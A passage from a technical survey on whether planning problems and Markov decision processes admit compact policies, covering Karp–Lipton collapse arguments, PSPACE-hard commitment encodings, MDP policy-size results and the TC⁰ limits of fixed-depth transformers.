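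If NP is in P/poly, there are small circuits that decide whether a formula is satisfiable. One can use them to find a satisfying assignment by fixing one variable at a time. The procedure sets the first variable to true and uses a circuit to check whether the remaining formula is satisfiable. If it isn't, the procedure changes the variable to false. It then moves on to the next variable. For the four clauses in the example, the circuit rejects x₁ = true, so x₁ becomes false, and it accepts true for both x₂ and x₃. A formula with *n* variables takes *n* checks, so the procedure fits into a circuit of polynomial size. A compact policy for the 3SAT structures makes this step unnecessary, because the T and F atoms at the end of a successful rollout already give an assignment.

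For a fixed *x*, the question "is there a *y* such that φ(*x*, *y*) holds?" is in NP, so we can translate it into a formula and find *y* by the same method. So there is a polynomial-size circuit *C* that takes *x* and returns a suitable *y* whenever one exists.

**Replacing the list by a circuit.** The Π₂ question now has the same answer as

is there a circuit *C* of polynomial size such that for every *x*, φ(*x*, *C*(*x*)) holds?

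If every *x* has a suitable *y*, the circuit from the previous step finds one each time, so such a *C* exists. Conversely, if any circuit *C* produces a suitable *y* for every *x*, then every *x* has one. We don't need to check that *C* solves other problems correctly, because we can check each of its outputs directly with φ.

The new question begins with "there is" and continues with "for every", so it belongs to Σ₂. The proof requires only that the circuit exist, so it works even if the advice is uncomputable.

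A question at the third level has the form "is there a *w* such that for every *x* there is a *y* ...?" For a fixed *w*, the part after "such that" is a Π₂ question, so one can rewrite it as "there is a circuit *C* such that for every *x* ...". The whole question becomes "are there a *w* and a *C* such that for every *x* ...?", which is in Σ₂ because the pair (*w*, *C*) can be treated as a single string. Third-level questions that begin with "for every" reduce to this case by negation. The same step brings the fourth level down to the third, and so on, so the entire hierarchy equals Σ₂.

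This result and the 3SAT structures together prove the theorem about policies. If all of these structures had compact complete policies, NP would be in P/poly, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

### Stronger collapses

The collapse would go further than Karp and Lipton showed. Köbler and Watanabe, in *New Collapse Consequences of NP Having Small Circuits*, proved that if NP is in P/poly, the whole hierarchy equals ZPP^NP. Jonsson and colleagues added this result to their theorem. ZPP^NP contains the problems that a randomized algorithm can solve without error in polynomial time on average, if it can get an immediate answer to any question in NP. The class lies inside Σ₂, and Jonsson and colleagues report that researchers believe it is strictly smaller.

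Hirsch and Volkovich (2026) explain in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse* that the proof uses a randomized algorithm to learn a good circuit for finding satisfying assignments, rather than asking whether one exists. The algorithm generates a candidate circuit and checks whether it fails on any satisfiable formula. This question is in NP, because such a formula and a satisfying assignment for it prove that the answer is "yes". The algorithm uses each formula it finds to improve its next candidate.

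So if compact complete policies existed for the 3SAT structures, a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle could find them efficiently, since a circuit for satisfiability is enough to build the policy.

Later results collapse the hierarchy to even smaller classes. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Linear Ordering Principle* (2025) lists five collapse classes, each contained in the next, with Σ₂ the largest and ZPP^NP the second largest. Hirsch and Volkovich show that the hierarchy equals a class called OMIN if and only if NP is in P/poly. They then prove a collapse to a class contained in both OMIN and two of the smallest previously known collapse classes. In this class, one procedure computes advice from the length of the input alone, a second checks the advice, and a third applies it to the input.

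### Why researchers doubt the collapse

Each level of the hierarchy corresponds to a game with a fixed number of moves, where the question is whether the first player has a move such that, whatever the opponent does, the first player has a winning reply, and so on for longer games. If the hierarchy collapsed to Σ₂, one could rewrite every such question about a ten-move game as a question about a two-move game that is only polynomially larger. Nobody has found a way to do this. Kabanets (2017) notes in *Lecture 7* that most researchers believe the levels are all different, and therefore treat a proof that a statement holds "unless the hierarchy collapses" as evidence for the statement.

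The assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse to P, so the assumption implies P ≠ NP. The reverse may not be true. As far as anyone knows, P and NP could differ while NP still had small circuits that no efficient algorithm can construct.

The theorem needs the stronger assumption only because it allows policies from any source. If an efficient algorithm produces the policy from the planning structure and the goal, then producing the policy and running it is a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT, which P ≠ NP already rules out. If the training is randomized, as it usually is for neural networks, the corresponding assumption is that no efficient randomized algorithm solves NP-complete problems. The argument for networks trainable in polynomial time therefore requires no assumption about the polynomial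 hierarchy.

All of these assumptions remain unproved. *Separating Circuits* (2021) describes the search for a specific problem in NP outside P/poly as still open.

The Karp–Lipton theorem helps prove a weaker statement. Ravi Kannan showed in 1982 that for every fixed power *k*, the polynomial hierarchy contains a problem without circuits of size *n*ᵏ. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) explains how to find such a problem in the hierarchy's second level, Σ₂, by considering two cases. If NP is not in P/poly, 3SAT has no circuits of size *n*ᵏ. If NP is in P/poly, the hierarchy equals Σ₂ by Karp–Lipton, so Kannan's problem is in Σ₂. But the problem changes with *k*, so this does not produce a single problem that needs circuits of more than polynomial size.

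The proven lower bounds for specific functions are tiny. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) gives the record for circuits with all types of two-input gate as about 3.1*n*, proved by Li and Yang, and notes that nobody can name a function in NP that needs 10*n* gates. The 3.1*n* record is lower than the 4.5*n* in Umans's slides because these circuits can use more types of gate. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) mentions a recent preprint by Mishra and Santhanam that reports about 3.5*n*.

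The remaining gap is wide for the 3SAT structures. With 100 variables and clauses that contain three different variables, the structure has 1,293,800 atoms. A bound of 3.5 gates per input, even if it applied to the structure's policies, would require only about 4.5 million gates. The simplest circuit that handles every formula checks, for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, whether the state contains any of the 161,700 clauses that the assignment makes false. This takes about 2 × 10³⁵ gates. For 20 variables, the same method needs about a billion gates, which is large but possible to build.

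## What changes with exponentially long plans or random outcomes?

The 3SAT solver built from a policy is fast because every run ends after polynomially many steps. Unrestricted planning has no such limit, so a solver that follows the policy may need exponential time even if the policy chooses each action quickly. Compact complete policies for all planning structures would still put NP in P/poly, because the 3SAT structures are among them. But deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, and following a policy for what may be exponentially many steps does not show that PSPACE would be in P/poly.

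A PSPACE version of the theorem would be stronger because it would need a weaker assumption. PSPACE contains NP, so if PSPACE has small circuits, NP does too. But as far as anyone knows, NP could have small circuits even if PSPACE does not.

### A small policy with a very long plan

Long plans do not by themselves require large policies. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* contains a planning problem that counts in binary. Its atoms x₁, …, xₙ are the bits of a number, with x₁ as the lowest. Action aᵢ requires xᵢ to be false and all lower bits to be true. It makes xᵢ true and the lower bits false, which adds one to the number. The goal is for every bit to be true. With three bits, the run from zero looks like this:

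| Number | x₃ x₂ x₁ | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 | a₁ |
| 1 | 0 0 1 | a₂ |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | a₁ |
| 3 | 0 1 1 | a₃ |
| 4 | 1 0 0 | a₁ |
| 5 | 1 0 1 | a₂ |
| 6 | 1 1 0 | a₁ |
| 7 | 1 1 1 | none (goal holds) |

Exactly one action applies in each state before the goal, so the policy only has to find the lowest false bit. For *n* atoms, a circuit can do this with 4*n* − 3 gates, counting the inputs. With 100 atoms, the circuit has 397 gates, but the plan from zero has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years to execute at a billion steps per second.

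A second version counts in Gray code, so every action changes just one atom. Most states allow two actions, one that counts up and one that counts down. The policy can tell them apart by checking whether the number of true atoms is odd or even, which again takes only a small circuit.

Very long plans can also be easy to find. In *Automatic Reductions from PH into STRIPS*, Porco, Machado and Bonet describe software that turns problems from the polynomial hierarchy into STRIPS problems. To prove that a graph has no valid colouring with three colours, a plan must rule out each candidate colouring in turn. The standard planner LAMA'11 took a few minutes to find plans of more than 100,000 and 400,000 actions for graphs with seven and eight vertices.

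Planning structures can have compact complete policies even when deciding whether the goal is reachable is PSPACE-complete. Bylander's hardness proof, which simulates a deterministic machine, provides an example. With binary codes for the machine's internal state, head position and symbols, every combination of atoms describes a configuration of the machine, and at most one action applies to it. A small circuit can find that action. If the goal is reachable, the only possible run leads there, so the circuit is a compact complete policy. Following it would eventually determine whether the goal is reachable, but only after exponentially many steps.

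### One action that decides a PSPACE question

We can avoid long runs by making the first action reveal the answer. The 3SAT encoding in which every plan starts by committing to "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" does this for NP. The derivation below extends the idea to all of PSPACE by having the rest of the plan simulate a machine.

Take any problem in PSPACE and a deterministic machine that solves it with polynomial memory and halts on every input. For inputs of length *n*, build a planning structure with the atoms that describe the machine's configuration and three more: *yes*, *no* and *done*. The actions are:

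| Action | Requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to "yes" | *yes* and *no* are false | adds *yes* |
| Commit to "no" | *yes* and *no* are false | adds *no* |
| Machine step (one copy for each commitment) | *yes* is true, or *no* is true in the other copy; the configuration fits the step | updates the configuration |
| Finish with "yes" | *yes* is true and the machine has accepted | adds *done* |
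| Finish with "no" | *no* is true and the machine has rejected | adds *done* |

The goal is *done*. In the initial state for an input *x*, the machine's memory contains *x*, and *yes*, *no* and *done* are all false. The atoms, actions and goal depend only on the length of *x*.

Every such initial state has a plan, which is to commit to the machine's actual answer, run the machine until it halts, and finish. Every plan must start with a commitment, because all the other actions require one. A wrong commitment makes the goal unreachable, because the machine still runs to its answer but then no action applies.

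A complete policy must therefore choose "yes" exactly when the machine accepts *x*, so evaluating it once, in the initial state, solves the problem. The policy depends only on the length of the input, so its description can serve as advice. If all planning structures had compact complete policies, every problem in PSPACE would be in P/poly.

After the first action, there is never more than one sensible action, so a small circuit can handle the rest of the run. Any need for a larger policy comes from choosing the first action.

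The argument depends on the commitment being irrevocable. Suppose we add one action that swaps *yes* and *no* after the machine has halted. Then a tiny policy is complete. It always commits to *yes*, runs the machine, swaps if the result does not match, and finishes. The problem the machine solves is as hard as before, but the policy can now correct a wrong first guess with one extra action.

The converse also holds, so all planning structures have compact complete policies if and only if PSPACE is in P/poly. Deciding whether a state has a plan of at most *k* steps is in PSPACE, even for exponentially large *k*. If PSPACE is in P/poly, small circuits can decide this, and a policy can use them in a binary search to find the length of the shortest plan from each state that one action can reach. The search takes only about *n* queries per action. The policy then takes an action that brings the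 goal one step nearer, so it follows a shortest plan.

The closest published argument is in Paolo Liberatore's *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems*. He uses planning problems that each have a single plan, whose first action depends on whether a formula is satisfiable, and concludes that choosing the next action is NP-hard even after preprocessing. In 2012, Bäckström and Jonsson listed as open whether a single efficient algorithm that could produce plans for all solvable instances would make P equal to PSPACE, and not just to NP. The derivation above appears to settle this. All of its instances are solvable, so an algorithm that quickly produced the first action of a plan would efficiently solve every problem in PSPACE.

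Bäckström and Jonsson also proved a limit on information prepared in advance other than a complete policy, such as control rules or a list of useful action sequences. Suppose polynomial-size information of this kind is attached to the atoms and actions of a planning structure. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no choice of information lets a polynomial-time algorithm decide, for every initial state and goal, whether a plan exists.

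### PSPACE would fall to the second level

If PSPACE is in P/poly, then NP is too, and the polynomial hierarchy collapses to Σ₂ by the Karp–Lipton theorem. A similar argument shows that PSPACE itself equals Σ₂.

It uses a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a Boolean formula in a fixed order. The first player wins if the finished assignment makes the formula true, and otherwise the second player wins. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, usually stated as the truth of a quantified Boolean formula. Unlike the games that define the levels of the hierarchy, this one can have as many moves as the formula has variables.

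If PSPACE is in P/poly, a small circuit can decide for every position of the game whether the first player can still force a win. The first player can therefore win from the start exactly if there is a small circuit *C* that marks the starting position as won and passes the following test at every position:

- If all variables have values, *C* marks the position as won exactly when the formula is true.
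- If it is the first player's turn, *C* marks the position as won exactly when it marks at least one of the two next positions as won.
- If it is the second player's turn, *C* marks the position as won exactly when it marks both next positions as won.

Each test takes polynomial time. A circuit that passes all of them is correct at the final positions, so it is correct one move earlier, and so on back to the start. The question has the form "is there a circuit such that for every position ...?", which belongs to Σ₂. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to this game, so PSPACE equals Σ₂.

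In the original Karp–Lipton proof, one could check each output of the circuit on its own. Here, the circuit's mark for one position can be checked only against its marks for the next two positions, so the test has to cover the whole game.

### Games against chance

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can have several possible outcomes, each with a known probability. States carry rewards, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward. A factored MDP describes its states by the values of many variables and its probabilities by short rules. Liberatore (2004), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives an example with ten coins and ten actions that each toss one coin. A full table of probabilities for this MDP has 10 × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 10,485,760 entries, but one sentence can describe it.

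Researchers already knew that computing a good policy from such a description is hard, but not whether a small one exists for each MDP. A solution that is hard to find can still have a short description. For example, a valid three-colouring of a graph may be hard to find, but it can be written as a list of colours. In 2002, Allender, Arora and colleagues showed in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that some MDPs have no good policy with a short description, assuming that PSPACE is not in P/poly.

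Their proof turns a conversation between Arthur and Merlin into an MDP. Arthur can toss coins but has only polynomial time, while Merlin has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is "yes". Arthur sends Merlin the results of his coin tosses as challenges, and Merlin replies. Merlin has a strategy that always convinces Arthur if the answer is "yes", but if the answer is "no", Arthur rejects with very high probability whatever Merlin does.

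For example, Merlin might claim that a graph has a valid three-colouring. Arthur picks a random edge and asks for the colours at its two ends, which must differ from each other and agree with Merlin's earlier replies. We have known since around 1990 that conversations of polynomial length are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

Allender and colleagues use Arthur's complete configuration as the state of the MDP, including his memory and the input. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and what they do depends on whose turn it is:

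- If Merlin is speaking, the action is the next bit he sends.
- If Arthur is tossing a coin, both actions give heads or tails with probability 1/2.
- If Arthur is computing, both actions carry out his next step.

Only accepting states give a reward, scaled so that an accepting run earns 1 in total. A policy for this MDP is a strategy for Merlin, who sees everything in Arthur's memory but not his future coin tosses. The expected reward of the best policy equals the probability that Arthur accepts when Merlin plays as well as possible.

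The MDP is otherwise very simple. Each variable's next value depends on a fixed number of current variables, because one step of a computation changes memory only near the read/write head. The reward depends on a single variable, which records whether Arthur has accepted.

Allender and colleagues prove that if PSPACE is not in P/poly, there is a family of factored MDPs for which small policies are far from optimal. For any two polynomials *p* and *q*, there are infinitely many sizes *n* at which no circuit of size *p*(*n*) achieves more than 1/*q*(*n*) of the best possible expected reward.

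The proof can use a rollout again because a conversation between Arthur and Merlin takes only polynomially many steps, even when it settles a PSPACE question. Suppose small circuits could always earn at least 1/*q*(*n*) of the optimum. Then we could answer a question about an input *x* by starting in the state that encodes *x* and playing the game repeatedly, with the circuit as Merlin and new coin tosses for Arthur each time. We would answer "yes" if Arthur ever accepted.

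Consider 5,000 games with 50-bit inputs and a circuit that earns only 1 percent of the optimum. Suppose also that when the answer is "no", Arthur accepts with probability at most 4⁻⁵⁰, which he can ensure by repeating his checks.

- If the right answer is "yes", the circuit convinces Arthur with probability at least 0.01 in each game. All 5,000 games fail with probability at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²².
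- If the right answer is "no", Arthur accepts at least once with probability at most 5,000 × 4⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁷.

There are only about 10¹⁵ inputs of 50 bits, so the advice can contain the circuit and a fixed list of coin tosses that works for all of them, as with randomized policies for 3SAT. This puts the problem in P/poly, which is a contradiction if the problem is not in P/poly.

With deterministic outcomes, a policy either reaches the goal from a state or does not, and the theorem rules out only small policies that always reach it. The result for random outcomes also rules out small policies that earn even a small fraction of the optimum from every state. A small policy could still do well from many starting states, though according to the paper it can fail from a non-negligible share of them.

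### The assumption behind the exponential version

Allender and colleagues state in a second theorem that, if PSPACE is not contained in AM, small circuits cannot come within even an exponential factor of the optimum. AM is the class of problems that an Arthur-Merlin protocol can settle with a constant number of questions, and they report that researchers generally believe it is smaller than PSPACE.

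This assumption is at least as strong as the one in the first theorem. If PSPACE were in P/poly, a small circuit could compute Merlin's replies in any of these conversations. Merlin could send Arthur this circuit, and Arthur could use it to carry out the rest of the conversation himself. PSPACE would then be in AM.

The paper does not write out the proof, but says it combines the MDP with a protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser for showing that a set is large. A new method is needed because a policy that convinces Arthur only once in 2ⁿ games will almost never do so in polynomially many games. Merlin can send the policy and then use the protocol to convince Arthur that enough sequences of coin tosses lead the policy to acceptance. This takes a constant number of questions, which is why AM appears in the assumption.

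### A formula drawn at random

Liberatore independently proved a similar result in the same year. Liberatore (2002), in *The Size of MDP Factored Policies*, uses one MDP for each number of variables, *n*, and lets chance write the formula. The run starts with an empty sequence. One action, *A*, adds a random literal, and after 3 × (2*n*)³ uses of it the sequence spells out a 3SAT formula. The policy then has two useful options:

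- It can declare the formula unsatisfiable, which earns a reward of 1.
- It can declare the formula satisfiable and let *n* coin tosses choose an assignment. This earns 2 × 2ⁿ if the assignment satisfies the formula and nothing otherwise.

If *k* of the 2ⁿ assignments satisfy the formula, the second option earns 2*k* on average, which is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2 if it is satisfiable. The optimal action after the last literal therefore reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. If every factored MDP had an optimal policy of polynomial size, NP would be in P/poly and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

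The deterministic theorems need a policy that works from many initial states. This MDP has only one initial state, but every formula can come up, so an optimal policy must choose correctly for all of them. However, the result depends heavily on exact optimality. With three variables, the policy draws 648 literals from six possibilities. Any particular sequence has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁴, so a policy that chooses wrongly after one such sequence loses almost nothing on average.

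Liberatore later compared the two results and noted that the one by Allender and colleagues needs a weaker assumption and also covers approximately optimal policies. He also described an earlier theorem by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) about MDPs in which the agent sees only part of the state. Unless PSPACE equals Σ₂, no algorithm can always compute the optimal action in such an MDP from a prepared string of polynomial length, even if the MDP's description lists every state separately.

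### Does a small policy exist?

Since some MDPs have no small optimal policy, a designer might ask whether a particular MDP has a policy that fits into a given amount of memory and earns at least a given reward. Liberatore found that, for runs of polynomial length, this problem is complete for the class NP^PP.

PP contains problems that amount to asking whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. In NP^PP, an algorithm guesses a solution and can then get immediate answers to questions in PP. Here the guess is a circuit of the permitted size, and the PP question is whether its expected reward is high enough. Computing that reward is difficult because it is a sum over exponentially many possible runs.

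Liberatore shows that the problem is as hard as any in the class by using an MDP in which the policy sets some variables of a formula and coin tosses set the others. The expected reward is the share of coin-toss outcomes that make the formula true. Finding a good policy means choosing values that make the formula true for at least half of those outcomes.

NP^PP contains the entire polynomial hierarchy, so limiting the size of the policy does not make the problem much easier. Without the limit, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which gives Liberatore a second proof that some optimal policies are large. If small optimal policies always existed, the limit would make no difference, and PSPACE would be contained in NP^PP, which he considers unlikely.

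Many algorithms for MDPs compute a value function, which gives the expected reward from each state, and derive their actions from it. Liberatore shows that deciding whether a small value function with a given reward exists is only Σ₂-complete, if one can quickly list the possible outcomes of each action. The problem is easier because one can check a value function state by state, much like the circuit in the formula game. But unless NP^PP equals Σ₂, the restriction to small value functions excludes some good policies, because some small policies have value functions with no small circuits.

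Liberatore also shows that if P equalled PSPACE, every factored MDP with polynomial-length runs would have a small optimal policy, provided the policy could use the history of the run. Proving without assumptions that some of these MDPs have no such policy would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ.

### One long plan

A reactive policy covers every state, but a single plan covers only the steps from one initial state, and it can have a compact description even when it is exponentially long. The binary counter's plan is an example. Let C₁ be the action a₁, and for *i* > 1 let Cᵢ stand for "Cᵢ₋₁, then aᵢ, then Cᵢ₋₁". These *n* short definitions, called macros, describe all 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

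Bäckström and Jonsson change the counter slightly by adding an atom *y* and giving every counting action two versions, one that makes *y* true and one that makes it false. The choice doesn't affect whether the plan reaches the goal, so there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) different plans. Telling them apart takes 2ⁿ − 1 bits, so almost none of them has a short description. Like Ginsberg's count of policies, this doesn't rule out a short description in the best case. The plan that always makes *y* false is as easy to describe as the original one.

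A planner could choose which plan to describe, so it is more useful to ask whether every solvable instance has at least one plan with a compact description. Bäckström and Jonsson distinguish two kinds of description. With random access, a small program receives a number *i* and quickly returns the *i*th action. With sequential access, a small program produces the actions in order, with a short delay before each one.

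They prove that random access is not always possible unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Their planning problem has a plan that works through every 3SAT formula with *n* variables. For each formula, the plan tries every assignment, checks every clause, and then takes one of two actions to report whether the formula is satisfiable. With three variables, there are eight clauses that contain each variable once, which gives 256 formulas. Each formula takes 91 actions, the 90th of which is the report, so the whole plan has 23,296 actions. Looking up a formula's report shows whether it is satisfiable, so random access would put 3SAT in P/poly.

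This plan is easy to read in order because only one action applies at each step. A small program can follow it from the start but cannot go directly to a later step.

The 3SAT encoding with a commitment has the opposite property. Each formula on its own has a plan with compact random access. The program stores a satisfying assignment if the formula has one, and otherwise stores a single bit and works out the rest by counting. But each formula needs its own stored bits, and no single compact policy can work for all the formulas unless NP is in P/poly. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson) compares compact policies and compact random-access descriptions in general and finds that neither includes the other. However, a compact policy does give sequential access to each of its plans, since running it produces the actions in order.

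In 2012, Bäckström and Jonsson left open whether every solvable instance has a plan with compact sequential access. They showed only that the programs providing this access would be hard to check. If such programs always existed and could be verified within the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy would contain PSPACE and therefore collapse.

Sequential access is always possible if every action has another that undoes it, although planning is still PSPACE-complete then. Bäckström and Jonsson's program runs an ordinary planner in the background. While the planner works, possibly for exponentially long, the program repeatedly takes an action and undoes it. When the planner has found a step that brings the goal nearer, the program takes that step and starts again. Bäckström and Jonsson call this "to some extent a nonsense algorithm", but it meets the definition and works from every state that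 has a plan.

The program is not a reactive policy, because it carries an unfinished computation from one action to the next. This kind of memory did not help with the 3SAT structures, where every run is short. It helps here only because the program can take any number of harmless steps. If the first action were an irrevocable commitment, the program could not gain time before choosing.

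## How much planning fits in one pass of a fixed-depth network?

The theorems against compact policies limit a policy's size but not its depth, so they allow polynomially many sequential steps of computation before each action. Most trained networks have a fixed number of layers, so they take far fewer steps, and take the same number for a problem with ten atoms as for one with ten thousand. Fixed depth seems to rule out problems much easier than 3SAT, including some that certainly have compact policies.

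### Circuits of constant depth

The class AC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. The AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs, because a constant-depth circuit of two-input gates could read only a constant number of bits.

The binary counter described earlier has a policy in AC⁰. Each action aᵢ needs one AND gate, which checks that xᵢ is false and all lower bits are true. So a plan can be exponentially long without requiring a deep policy.

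The Gray-code counter does require more depth, because its policy depends on whether the number of true atoms is odd or even. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that this function, parity, is not in AC⁰. If the goal is the last number in the count, no complete policy for the counter is in AC⁰ either. This lower bound does not rely on any unproved assumption.

The larger class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. With constant inputs added, these gates can test whether at least *k* or at most *k* inputs are 1. A circuit can then compute parity by testing, for each odd *k*, whether exactly *k* atoms are true and combining the answers with an OR gate. For 100 atoms, this takes 151 gates in three layers.

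Researchers believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, but nobody has proved that it differs even from NP.

### Why one transformer pass stays within TC⁰

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each with a vector of numbers. In every layer, an attention step gives each token a weighted average of the vectors of other tokens, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A feedforward step then transforms each vector separately.

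Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through a fixed number of such layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that each number inside the network has O(log *n*) bits for an input of *n* tokens, which is enough to point to any position in the input. For example, 18 bits can number every position in the 256k-token context window that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) mention in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision.

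The proof replaces each part of the network with a shallow circuit. Matching two positions, or transforming one, uses a fixed number of these short numbers, so the result depends on at most *c* × log₂ *n* bits for some constant *c*. Those bits have at most *n*ᶜ possible settings, so a lookup table of polynomial size covers them all. According to *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), a circuit of depth 3 with at most (2ᵏ + *k* + 1) × *d* gates can compute any function from *k* bits to *d* bits. Multiplying two 10-bit numbers this way takes up to 21 million gates, more than necessary, but the depth stays at 3.

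Attention must also add up *n* numbers, one from each position. Constant-depth circuits can do this, but only with majority gates. Each layer therefore has constant circuit depth, and so does the whole network.

Because the weights are the same for every input length, an algorithm with logarithmic memory can write down the circuit for each *n*, which makes the circuit family logspace-uniform. Without uniformity, TC⁰ contains uncomputable problems, as P/poly does. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) proves the stronger result that an algorithm can describe the circuits in logarithmic time.

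### Planning is beyond a single pass

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that these transformers cannot solve any problem outside logspace-uniform TC⁰. Planning in general is one such problem, because it is PSPACE-complete. Logarithmic memory is enough to solve every problem in logspace-uniform TC⁰, but a classic theorem shows that it is not enough for PSPACE-complete problems. So no single transformer of this kind can decide in one pass, for every instance, whether a plan exists. Merrill and Sabharwal also list satisfiability and systems of linear equations as unsolvable for these transformers, but planning is the only problem on their list for which the result does not depend on an unproved assumption.

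The same is true of choosing actions. In the planning structures where a plan must first commit to "yes" or "no" as a machine's answer, correctly choosing the first action of a complete policy requires solving a PSPACE-complete problem. A single transformer that chose this action correctly in all of these structures would solve PSPACE-complete problems with logarithmic memory, which is impossible.

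This argument requires one set of weights for all sizes. If each structure can have its own network, the weights can act as advice, and the conclusion again depends on unproved assumptions. Unconditional proofs are difficult partly because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, lower bounds for transformers in which every position can attend to every other would also give lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit that standard methods cannot handle.

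### A small policy that seems to need depth

The commitment idea also produces a planning task that is easy for a compact policy but apparently not for a shallow one. This task replaces the machine with a Boolean circuit of *n* gates, which the initial state describes. For each gate, atoms record its type and which earlier gates feed into it. About *n*³ atoms are enough to describe every circuit of this size, so one structure and one goal cover them all.

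| Action | Requires | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to "yes" or to "no" | no commitment yet | *yes* or *no* |
| Compute a gate | a commitment; values for the gates that feed it | the gate's value |
| Finish with "yes" | *yes*; the last gate has value 1 | *done* |
| Finish with "no" | *no*; the last gate has value 0 | *done* |

The goal is *done*. Suppose gate 1 is the constant 1, gate 2 is NOT gate 1, gate 3 is the OR of gates 1 and 2, and gate 4 is the AND of gates 2 and 3. Their values are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the plan must begin by committing to "no". A plan that commits to "yes" can still compute all four gates, but it can never reach *done*.

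A compact complete policy exists. Before its first action, it evaluates the gates in order, which takes a polynomial-size circuit whose depth grows with *n*. After the commitment, constant depth is enough, because the policy only has to find a gate that has no value yet but whose inputs all have values.

A constant-depth network seems unable to always choose the right commitment, because the choice can require evaluating a circuit. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. If a transformer could always choose correctly in one pass, all of P would lie in TC⁰, and any polynomial-time computation could be done in constant time with enough parallel processors.

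When each gate in a long chain depends on the previous one, the obvious way to evaluate the chain takes one step per gate. Some chains have a shortcut, such as counting the true inputs instead of computing parity one bit at a time. But a constant-depth policy would need a shortcut for every chain.

Merrill and Sabharwal list a closely related P-complete problem, the satisfiability of Horn formulas, which consist of rules such as "if *p* and *q* hold, so does *r*". An action works like such a rule if it requires only that certain atoms be true and has no delete effects. Deciding whether a goal is reachable with these actions is therefore also P-complete, although an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem by applying actions until nothing new becomes true.

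All these limits are asymptotic. A network with 100 layers may be able to evaluate circuits with dozens of levels, at roughly one level per layer. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers might easily solve the problems on their list when the input is short.

### Simple rules with complex values

In reinforcement learning, a network can learn functions such as the model, the policy or the optimal Q-function. The model consists of the transition function (what each action does) and the reward function. The optimal Q-function gives the expected total reward for taking a certain action in a certain state and acting optimally afterwards. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) showed that the Q-function can need a much larger constant-depth circuit than the model.

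In the first example, a state is a string of *n* bits and an action flips two chosen bits. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the all-zero state, and a run lasts *n* steps. AC⁰ circuits can compute both the effect of an action and the reward. But every action preserves parity, so the agent can earn a reward only if the number of 1s is even. A circuit for the optimal Q-function could therefore be used to compute parity, which AC⁰ circuits cannot do.

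In the main example, the state has *b* control bits, which hold a pointer, and *n* = 2ᵇ − 1 further bits, which must match a target string. One action moves the pointer to its next value, and the other flips the bit at the pointer's current position. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step once all *n* further bits match the target and the pointer has reached its final value.

With three control bits there are seven bits to match, and a run lasts 15 steps. If three bits are wrong at the start, the agent needs seven steps to move the pointer through its values and three to flip the wrong bits, which leaves five rewarded steps. In general, *k* wrong bits leave *n* + 1 − *k* rewarded steps, so the optimal value determines *k*. The first binary digit of *k* is 1 exactly when more than half of the bits are wrong. The Q-function must therefore compute majority, which is also outside AC⁰. Both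 lower bounds are unconditional.

However, both examples have simple policies that fit in AC⁰. For the pointer, Zhu and colleagues use an optimal policy that flips the current bit if it is wrong and otherwise moves on. In the parity example, the agent can flip the first and last 1 until none remain. An agent that chooses actions by comparing Q-values would need a function that is harder to compute than the policy.

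Zhu and colleagues also trained small networks on five simulated robot tasks, including a walking robot and an inverted pendulum. With two hidden layers of 32 units, the networks approximated the transition and reward functions with much lower relative error than the Q-function in every task. These results are consistent with the theory, but they measure how well trained networks fit data, so they do not show that the tasks contain anything like parity or majority.

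### When the policy is hard too

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the gap in the pointer example disappears for real networks, because the example's Q-function is in TC⁰ and feedforward networks with a constant number of layers can compute it. They therefore constructed a decision problem whose policy is hard as well.

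The state contains a 3SAT formula with *n* clauses, an assignment to *n* variables and a step counter. The agent first chooses whether to try or give up. If it tries, its next *n* actions set the variables one by one, and it earns 1 at the end if the assignment satisfies the formula. If it gives up, it earns 0.5 at the end regardless. Trying is therefore optimal exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

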